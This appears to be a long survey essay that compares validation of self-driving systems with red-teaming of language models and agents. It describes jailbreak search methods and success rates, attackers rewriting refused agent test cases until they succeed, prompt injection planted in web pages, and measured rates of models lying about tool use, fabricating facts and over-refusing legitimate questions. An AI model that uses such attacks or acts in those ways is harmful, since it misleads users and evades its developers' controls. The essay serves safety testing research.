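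Kilic and colleagues check their calculation against a simple formula, in which the loss in decibels per kilometre is 1.45 times the rain rate to the power 0.64. At 30 millimetres per hour, light that travels to a car 50 metres away and back loses about a quarter of its strength. The rain rate and a random seed determine what happens to the entire point cloud, so the searcher can make the rain heavier or try another seed, but can't delete only the points that matter most.

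These limits are reliable only if the physics behind them is correct. Kilic and colleagues point out that one earlier simulator spread false reflections evenly over distance, although drops close to the sensor are more likely to return enough light to be detected. Two earlier models used a mistaken formula that let the sensor detect an object that reflected no light. A search moves towards whatever makes the system fail, so it may well exploit mistakes like these.

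### Crashes that nobody would fix

A scene can be useless even when every parameter is within its range. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing. The searcher controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors, both within fixed limits. In all 25 failures that adaptive stress testing returned for a version with two cars and two pedestrians, the car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved too close to it, which no software could have prevented.

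In a version with one pedestrian, they therefore changed what counted as a failure. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, rules that define safe distances and the proper response when a situation becomes dangerous. A collision counted only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run. The search then found more informative failures, including one in which sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

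*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) offers a more direct test. It replaces the software that drives the car with a program trained to avoid collisions. If the replacement avoids the collision, the original failure was avoidable.

Researchers can also restrict what other road users do. *KG-ASG* (2026) requires simulated traffic to be plausible, physically possible and consistent with the rules of the road. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) uses patterns of human driving to avoid oddities such as two cars colliding rear to rear.

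*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps movement realistic and limits unavoidable crashes. It divides a car's possible movements into 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. The searcher controls one car near the test car and may choose only from the movements that a model trained on recorded traffic estimates are most likely at that moment. The searcher picks the movement that brings the two cars closest together, unless a second model estimates that the test car could then no longer avoid a crash.

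| Movements allowed | Avoidability limit | Collisions when the test car repeats its recorded path | Scenes that a reacting planner handles | Mismatch with real speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | Yes | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 20 | No | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 |
| 50 | Yes | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | Yes | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

With ten movements to choose from, the searcher rarely causes a collision. With fifty, it causes slightly more collisions than with twenty, but the other car's speeds no longer resemble real traffic. Without the avoidability limit, the planner fails in almost half the scenes. Cui and colleagues treat these failures as unavoidable crashes, although a better planner might have avoided some of them.

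### Where text differs, and by how much

Driving searches are manageable because they vary a few scene parameters, from which a simulator produces the image or point cloud. No simulator can turn a few numbers into everything that a user might ask a language model. The number of possible inputs does not explain this difference, since a thousand-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 versions and a one-megapixel colour image has more than 10^7,000,000. Text consists of discrete tokens, whereas positions and rain rates vary continuously, but this is a difference of degree, since Cui and colleagues already treat driving as a sequence of tokens.

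There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, note that researchers who attack image classifiers quickly settled on a limit to how far an attack may move the pixel values. Those who study jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get around a model's safety training, have no such standard. For text, the lack of a probability matters more than the lack of a distance, because the rain search relied on a probability and needed no distance.

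Small edits to text differ in kind from small edits to a driving scene because they can leave the tester without a known right answer. Removing fifteen lidar points doesn't move the vehicle, so the tester can measure the error against the same right answer as before. Even when a search moves the vehicle, the simulator provides the new position. In text, deleting "not" from "do not delete the backups" reverses what a good assistant should do, and no simulator provides the new right answer, so a person or another model has to judge it again after every edit.

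The pedestrians at the crossing show that driving engineers cannot tell from parameter ranges whether a scene is valid either, so that difference is again one of degree. Red-teamers also get failures as useless as a collision caused by a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write prompts that would lead a target to produce a given sentence, and some versions mostly learned to ask the target to repeat it. The driving remedy does not work as well for chatbots. If a replacement driver avoids the crash, good driving was possible, but a replacement chatbot could avoid every harmful reply by refusing every request.

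A tool-using agent has a second input channel, because it also reads emails, files and web pages. Cars have several channels too, and a simulator has to keep them consistent, just as a test environment has to keep a file deleted after the agent deletes it. But the data an agent reads can include instructions to do anything its tools allow. Stop signs are instructions too, but traffic law fixes the list of signs.

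Finally, the author of the input may react to the system, as simulated drivers in Scenic do. A hostile user also learns from failed attempts, unlike a scene parameter such as rain.

### Test cases built from parts

For agents, the closest thing to Scenic is a test case with named parts. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) gives each case four main parts: the user's instruction, the content of the environment, the source of the danger, and the sequence of tool calls that would lead to harm. An agent might leak a social security number because its user asks it to email the number to a friend, or because a message in the inbox requests it. A language model reads the list of the agent's tools, proposes harmful outcomes, and writes several cases for each. It sees the earlier cases so that it doesn't repeat them.

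For each agent and type of risk, 30 such cases contained 28.4 different tool sequences on average, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote each case independently in a single step. Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed benchmark, had 5.8, but it had far fewer cases. When Zhou and colleagues cut their own set to the same size, their set had 6.6. Most of the advantage over the benchmark therefore comes from being able to write more cases.

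In the next stage, an attacker rewrites the cases that the agent refused, with up to three attempts at each. Free rewriting could turn a case into a different test, so the reward includes a score for keeping the original risk, tool sequence and intent. This constraint is weaker than a requirement in Scenic. A fully faithful rewrite earns at most 0.4 for faithfulness, while a successful attack earns 1, so an unfaithful attack that the judge accepts as a success scores higher than a faithful one that fails, apart from the rewards for correct format. A language model also has to judge whether the intent is the same, whereas Scenic can check by geometry whether two cars overlap.

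A trained attacker with 8 billion parameters succeeded on 57.6% of the refused cases where the danger came from the user and 48.9% of those where it came from the environment. An attacker that could change only the user's message would have missed the successes that came from the environment.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) comes closer still to bounded parameters. It varies twelve features of the agent's situation independently in eleven test environments, and estimates each feature's effect on unsanctioned behaviour from more than 600,000 samples across 23 models. The most consistent trend was that more capable models were more sensitive to a conflict between goals, although models differed a lot. This design can show which of the twelve features matter but, like a Scenic program, it can't discover a feature it wasn't set up to vary.

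### Fluency filters and trained investigators

Most red-teaming work sets a simpler limit by requiring fluent text, usually measured by perplexity under a language model. Boreiko and colleagues object that such scores are not comparable between models, are hard to interpret, and come from neural networks that an attacker can fool. They instead use a bigram model, which estimates each token's probability from the token before it, based on counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of public text. A prompt passes if no stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that admits 99.9% of real text.

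This limit is very loose. A model that gave every token in Llama 2's vocabulary an equal chance would have a perplexity of about 32,000. But the filter still rejects the usual output of the strongest attack they tested, a random search over tokens. When they restricted that attack to text that passes the filter, its average success rate across ten models fell only from 89% to 82%. PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the request in ordinary prose, succeeded 13% of the time with or without the filter. The filter removes the most obvious gibberish but does not confine the search to text that people write.

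Li and colleagues try to build plausibility into the searcher itself. Their investigator model learns to run the target backwards, from a reply y to a prompt x that would produce it. For the jailbreak experiments, they started with prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They recorded the target's replies and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. In further training, the investigator maximises

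E[ log p(y | x) ] + β₁ H + β₂ E[ log p(x) ]

Here p is the target model's probability, and H is the entropy of the investigator's prompts. The first term rewards prompts that produce the desired reply, the second rewards variety, and the third rewards fluency. If both weights are 1, the best investigator produces prompts in proportion to p(x) · p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability, under the target model, that a prompt came before the given reply. Combining likelihood and entropy in this way solves the problem of the most likely failure being untypical, but here p comes from the target model. In practice fluency can have little weight. In an experiment on ordinary web text, β₁ was 0.6 and the fluency weight β₂ was only 0.1.

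After the first stage of training, the investigator succeeded on 42% of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 25 attempts at each. Further training raised this to at least 98%. Li and colleagues also replaced WildChat with UltraChat, a collection written entirely by language models. The success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was still 100%, but the success rate of the same attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% with WildChat to zero with UltraChat. They had suspected that WildChat contains attacks written by users, which would help the investigator. If so, training on real conversations does not by itself steer a search towards innocent use.

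The same method can find failures that look ordinary. When the goal was to make the target support a common misconception, the investigator succeeded in 85% of 3,600 cases. In one case, it asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target replied that the colour of the cape plays a part. Anyone might ask that question, but the method doesn't estimate how many people do.

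Later investigators are often off-the-shelf models with tools rather than specially trained ones. The agent in *AuditBench* (2026) can write the beginning of the target's reply, and some of its tools read or change the target's internal activations. These abilities help uncover hidden behaviour, but ordinary chatbot users don't have them, so a failure that depends on them may be unreachable in normal use.

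### Perplexity and what users write

Perplexity under the tested model measures how well that model predicts a text, not how often users write it. Users may rarely write some low-perplexity texts and often write some high-perplexity ones.

Typing errors are common, but language models assign them low probability. Suppose a message of 20 tokens contains two errors, each of which makes one token a thousand times less probable. Together they raise the message's log-perplexity by 0.69, which is nearly the whole gap between ASTPrompter and the AdvPrompter baseline. Hardy and colleagues presented that gap as a substantial gain in likelihood. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated customers, found that typing errors, filler words and unfinished sentences are widespread in real dialogues but often missing from model-written ones. For simulated users based on Gemini and Doubao models, the lack of such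 imperfections was a reason for judging them non-human in 93.8% to 98.8% of cases.

Bland model prose, by contrast, scores as likely because a model mostly produces text that it predicts well, but few users write that way. In the ASTPrompter experiments, the untuned Llama's own passages scored as more likely than prompts written by people. Studies of simulated users show some of the differences. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' turns contained polite expressions such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of real users' turns. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play each of 530 real participants. The simulated users chose different topics and were much more like one another than the real participants were. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found simulated users too wordy, but *Lost in Simulation* found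 that simulated and real users wrote similar numbers of words per turn.

These differences affect test results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, customer-service agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered all the relevant information and never became truly frustrated. A red-team search that favours text like that of the simulated users could miss failures that impatient users cause every day.

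Perplexity under the tested model is also a flawed stand-in for p(x) because it changes whenever the developer changes the model, whereas the probability of heavy rain doesn't depend on which detector a car uses. The same attack could therefore count as realistic against one version of the model and unrealistic against the next. The fixed bigram model avoids this problem, but its counts come from sources such as web pages, books and code rather than messages to chatbots.

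Comparing test messages with real ones is more promising. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) does this for simulated users by measuring message length, linguistic patterns and the number of grammatical errors. Developers can also set some of these features directly. For example, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) instructs one type of simulated user to mistype roughly one word in five. A red-team search could use such measures to limit its messages, much as Scenic limits a car's position to a range. The messages would then look more like those of real users, but a developer would still not know how many users make the same request.

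## How often each input occurs: operational domains and general-purpose models

Testers often confuse three things: the conditions a system should handle, how often each condition occurs in use, and the mix of cases in a test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the difference with a program that distinguishes photographs of cats and dogs. The program classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly, and its developer has promised a customer in Germany 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86%, and would reject the program. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use is 90.7%, which meets the promised figure.

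In driving, the set of conditions that a system should handle is its operational design domain (ODD). Here it is photographs of dogs and cats in Germany, and it is the same for both testers. The ratio of four to three is the input distribution, the p(x) of the earlier formulas. The 900 cats and 100 dogs are a test set. Either tester could have corrected the result without taking another photograph, by weighting the two accuracies by the real ratio:

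(4/7) × 95% + (3/7) × 85% = 90.7%

But the ratio has to come from somewhere else, because neither the ODD nor the test set contains it.

### How driving engineers write down the domain

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions a driving system is designed for, including limits on weather, place, time of day, road type and traffic. UN News (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted global rules on automated driving in June 2026. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft rules required manufacturers to state geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

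Engineers can write such a description in a form that a program can check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a car in Sweden. Lanes must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and whoever fills in the template must state whether traffic drives on the left or the right. The program can reject a test scene with a lane 3.5 metres wide because it is outside the domain.

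None of this specifies how often a condition occurs. A condition inside the ODD can be very rare, such as hail in a domain that includes all weather, and one outside it can be common, such as snow in a northern city where robotaxis stop running when it snows. Wiesbrock points out that a plain list of conditions can't express that summer is warmer than winter, because it can only allow or forbid each combination of season and temperature.

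Wiesbrock addresses this by adding probabilities to the list. An engineer enters how often each season and each temperature occurs, along with a function for how temperature depends on season. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination. Wiesbrock demonstrates this for trains that detect obstacles on the track. The method makes the probabilities easier to write down and maintain, but someone still has to measure them.

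### How they measure frequency

The simplest measure of frequency is distance. US regulators publish a file of crashes involving automated cars, but it doesn't record how far the cars drove, so *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's own mileage figures. Dividing crashes by miles gives a crash rate for the mix of conditions those cars met, but doesn't show what that mix was.

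Engineers need recordings of traffic to find out how often particular conditions occur. One well-studied case is the cut-in, where a vehicle from the next lane moves in ahead of the test car. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, extracted 2,916 cut-ins from highD, a collection of motorway traffic recordings. They described each cut-in by four numbers: the forward speeds of the two vehicles, the sideways speed of the vehicle changing lanes, and the distance between them at the start.

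They then tried two ways of estimating the probability of every possible cut-in, including unrecorded ones. Kernel density estimation centers a small distribution on each recorded cut-in and averages them. Normalizing flows use a neural network to reshape a simple bell-shaped distribution until it fits the recordings. With each distribution, they simulated how a model driver would react and estimated the probability of a collision.

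The estimate was about 40 times higher with kernel density estimation than with normalizing flows. The flows fitted unseen cut-ins better overall, but they had no advantage for extreme cut-ins, which are rarely recorded and are the only ones that lead to collisions. De Gelder and colleagues had no true value to compare with, so they could not say which estimate was closer. Both estimates fell as the researchers added data. With few recordings, the hills in kernel density estimation have to be wide, so they spread probability into dangerous cut-ins that may hardly ever occur.

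So even for one manoeuvre described by four numbers, uncertainty about p(x) can change the estimated risk 40-fold. The inputs to a general-purpose language model can't be described by a short list of numbers.

### A domain for each use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model as a whole without an operational design domain (ODD). The paper uses the usual safety-engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability of a hazard with its severity. Both depend on where people use the system. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm, and aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, not aircraft in general. Khlaaf calls evaluating the risk of a general-purpose model "intractable" because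 it has so many applications, each with its own hazards.

Khlaaf proposes defining a domain for each intended use and assessing the uses one at a time. Each domain's description has five parts: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability), and the assets at stake. An assessor looks for hazards in each combination of these. In one worked example, a skin-cancer classifier's training data contain too few images of darker skin. The application is human health, the hazard arises in the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible harm is a missed cancer.

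This is a good way to find hazards that a general test would miss, but it does less than an ODD for a car. A program can check whether a lane is 2.8 metres wide more easily than whether a message belongs to "human health". Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of each hazard to future research. A company could therefore define a complete domain for its medical assistant and still not know how often patients ask about drug doses.

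Developers of general-purpose chatbots usually define their domain by forbidding certain uses and allowing everything else, which Skoglund and colleagues call a permissive definition. Such a definition can work for a car because engineers can start with a catalogue of roads and weather and remove items from it. No one has a catalogue of everything people might ask a chatbot.

### When the conversation leaves the domain

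Defining a domain for each use limits risk only if the system stays inside it. Under the EU regulation, a car that reaches the edge of its ODD can perform a manoeuvre that brings it to a safe stop. A chatbot's closest equivalent is to refuse the request.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested whether it does. They used written instructions to turn each model into 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. The instructions listed what the assistant should answer and what it should refuse. Each assistant then received 50 questions that belonged to its job and 3,351 exam questions that did not. In a further test, a language model first rewrote the exam questions to look as if they belonged to the job, without changing what they asked. The table gives the results for English.

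| Model | Job questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 mostly kept to their assigned tasks, but several popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on, did not. Mistral refused most disguised off-topic questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. One failure could also lead to others. A personnel assistant built on Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one.

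Adding a reminder after each question helped some models. When Lei and colleagues reminded Llama 3.3 to focus on its original instructions, it refused 85.4% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of the legitimate ones. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, accept only 56.6% of legitimate questions, down from 96.7%.

A bank's assistant does no harm by answering an exam question. Lei and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that the company has lost control of its assistant, which goes a little far, since a model that helps with physics homework may still protect account details. But the results show that a company can't assume its written instructions determine which inputs the model will act on. We can't tell from them how many customers go off topic, because the exam questions are a test set, not a sample of what customers ask.

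Uses also change after release. A car company knows when it is entering a new country, and regulators can require it to reassess safety. A UN drafting proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require an amended safety case (the documented argument that the car is safe enough) before a car operates under traffic laws it has not yet been shown to be able to follow. But people can start using a chatbot for something new overnight without telling anyone, so a list of intended uses goes out of date.

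### Replaying real conversations

A developer can work around the missing domain by drawing a random sample of the requests a popular chatbot receives each day, without having to list its uses. Similarly, a tester who photographs dogs and cats at random in Germany will get roughly the right ratio of one to the other without looking it up.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They took a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message and had the new model write the next reply. A language-model grader then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The share of replies that the grader flagged was the forecast for the new model.

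This is plain sampling, the simplest way to estimate a failure probability. Adaptive stress testing compares the probabilities of different disturbances, so it needs a numerical value for p(x). Plain sampling needs only draws from p, so nobody has to estimate how likely a particular message is. But the draws come from the old model's users, so the forecast relies on the new model's users behaving in much the same way.

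The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

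### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI usually tests its models on hard prompts, selected from real conversations because they had made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are very different from those in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of replies to hard prompts but in 0.11% of replies to ordinary users, about a sixtieth as often.

Results on hard-prompt tests often didn't rise and fall with the rates in use, though the tests could still have been useful if they had. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent crime rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate in use fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. When the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the hard prompts in 54%.

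Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the six misses for the hard prompts involved support for extremism. In those three cases, neither the old model nor the new one had failed on any hard prompt, so the test gave no direction, which counted as a miss. When all 27 comparable cases are included, regardless of the size of the change, the counts are 20 and 16.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also used the simulation to forecast the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

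Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so any forecast that gets the order roughly right will correlate well with the actual rates. A high correlation is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

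### The forecast it failed to beat

Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would do better than this assumption of no change, but it did not (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the individual forecasts per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
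| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable the actual counts would be if the forecast were correct, so an error by a given factor worsens the score more when the misbehaviour is common. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which worsened its score more than any other category did.

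In that category, the registered rate for GPT-5.2 was mistakenly copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. With the error, the simulation did better than that assumption on average, though not by a statistically significant amount. With the correction, it did worse. Williams and colleagues also corrected a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse, which reduced the simulation's advantage over them but did not eliminate it (p = 0.047). Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the result as confirmation.

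They argue that assuming no change is hard to beat because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The weakness of this defence is that a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change. Still, the simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which an assumption of no change could not have done.

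### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 in the same simulated environment after its release, using conversations that its own users had started. Any gap between this run and real use must come from the environment, while any gap between this run and the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, must come from the change in conversations.

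Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The sample from p was fairly good, but f, the function that turns an input into an outcome, differed from the one users encountered. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a technical difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed it.

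The problem is harder for agents, because their behavior depends on files, websites and other tools that constantly change. In a separate trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, one language model simulated the tools, and another tried to pick the real continuation of a session from a pair, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator could use the original session, the code, a store of past tool results and read-only network services.

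The change in conversations caused less error, but it still mattered. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

### A test for outsiders

Only the developer has the private conversations. To see what an outside auditor could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Li and colleagues used to train their investigator. WildChat contains users' conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024.

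Forecasts made with WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those made with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

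That is a fairly good result for conversations two or three years old, and it gives red-teamers outside the large companies a rough estimate of p(x). It may not hold for other developers' models, since WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's. Red-teamers can also learn little from it about agents, because WildChat consists of chats.

### What a sample of past conversations leaves out

Old conversations underrepresent uses that only the new model makes possible, because few people will have asked its predecessor to do something it couldn't. The simulation also produces just one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. This matters most for hostile users, because the sample includes their attacks on the old model at the rate they occurred, but not the attacks they will develop after studying the new one.

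The study also left out a lot of current use. It covered only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from other companies' software. People with something to hide may well prefer temporary chats. Most of the narrow assistants that Khlaaf and Lei and colleagues have in mind would be found in other companies' software, so the forecasts don't cover the uses for which a stated domain makes most sense.

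Finally, sampling can only find failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive. Williams and colleagues found none in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. This only rules out kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, and that assumes their audit catches everything that appears at least ten times. An earlier audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

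OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for rarer failures. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong, as in importance sampling.

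## Adversarial and naturally occurring triggers

Rain sometimes removes lidar points from the front of a vehicle, and an attacker can do the same with a laser. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes one such attack, which removes the points that come from a real obstacle so that the detector no longer finds it. Rain and the attack may expose the same weakness in the detector, but weather records help an engineer predict only the failures caused by rain. Similarly, records of past conversations with a chatbot help predict only the failures that arise in ordinary use.

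### Weaknesses and what sets them off

Driving engineers have separate terms for a weakness and the event that exposes it. The terms come from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, which covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them is broken.

The weakness is called a functional insufficiency. It can be an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, or a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on what the equipment or software can do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates the first with a driving function that can't handle unusual motorway signs because its specification left them out, and the second with a front radar with limited range.

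A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car behind it has two insufficiencies: its sensors can only partly detect what the truck is carrying, and its designers specified an evasive manoeuvre that doesn't work well enough when something falls off. The ice on the roof triggers the first insufficiency, so the car doesn't increase its distance, and ice falling from the truck triggers the second.

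Putze and colleagues also found that the standard's definitions of both terms depend on "hazardous behaviour", which the standard never defines. They suggest defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm.

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts, but faults and environmental triggers can overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside the sensor, where the crack is a fault and the moisture is an environmental trigger.

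The two terms also apply to language models. An agent has an insufficiency of specification if its developer set no rule about which system settings it may change, and a performance insufficiency if it loses track of its instructions in a long document. The two are harder to tell apart than in a car because users write part of the specification with every request.

### Four sources of triggers

Triggers differ in where they come from, and for cars this determines which standard applies.

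| Source of the trigger | Driving example | Language-model example | Standard for the driving case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural conditions | Fog that the software mistakes for an obstacle | An ambiguous request to set up a user account | ISO 21448 |
| Foreseeable misuse | A driver who stops watching the road while an assistance system steers | Someone who puts an agent built for one owner into a group chat | ISO 21448 |
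| Deliberate attack by the user | An owner who hacks the car's software to remove a safety limit | A user who words a request to get around the model's safety training | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Attack by a third party | A sticker on a vehicle that makes the detector see an empty road | Instructions planted in a web page that an agent reads | ISO/SAE 21434 |

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the source of the fog example, examines possible triggers for the emergency brake of a small robot vehicle. Heavy fog could make the vehicle brake with no obstacle ahead, heavy snow could shorten the range of its lidar, and heavy rain could lengthen its braking distance.

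The group chat comes from *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. In February 2026, they let twenty researchers interact with agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software whose security advice is not to let agents serve several users at once. The researchers ignored this advice on purpose, but other people could easily ignore it without thinking.

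ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. It also excludes feature abuse, defined as deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Some attacks by users may therefore fall outside both standards. For example, a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the attention monitor is abusing a feature, but may not be exploiting a security vulnerability in the usual sense.

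Researchers don't always separate adversarial triggers from naturally occurring ones. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses the SOTIF process to study attacks on sensors, since that process already examines what happens when a sensor reaches its limits. Combining the two makes sense for repairing a weakness, because the same repair may help against both rain and lasers, but it works less well for deciding how urgent the repair is.

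### When rarity helps and when it doesn't

The argument for treating attacks separately starts from the fact that how often a natural trigger such as fog occurs doesn't depend on how well a detector handles it. A trigger that occurs in one hour of driving out of a million can cause a failure in at most that one hour, and an equally severe trigger that occurs ten times as often deserves ten times the concern. ISO 21448 accounts for this with occurrence, the probability of encountering the triggering condition in operation. This is separate from exposure, which concerns whether the car is in a situation where its behaviour could hurt someone. For a car that brakes unnecessarily in fog, occurrence depends on how often there is fog, and exposure depends on how often another vehicle is following closely.

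The second premise is that attackers choose inputs that work. An attacker who knows of one message that makes a chatbot fail will send it, even if other users would almost never write it.

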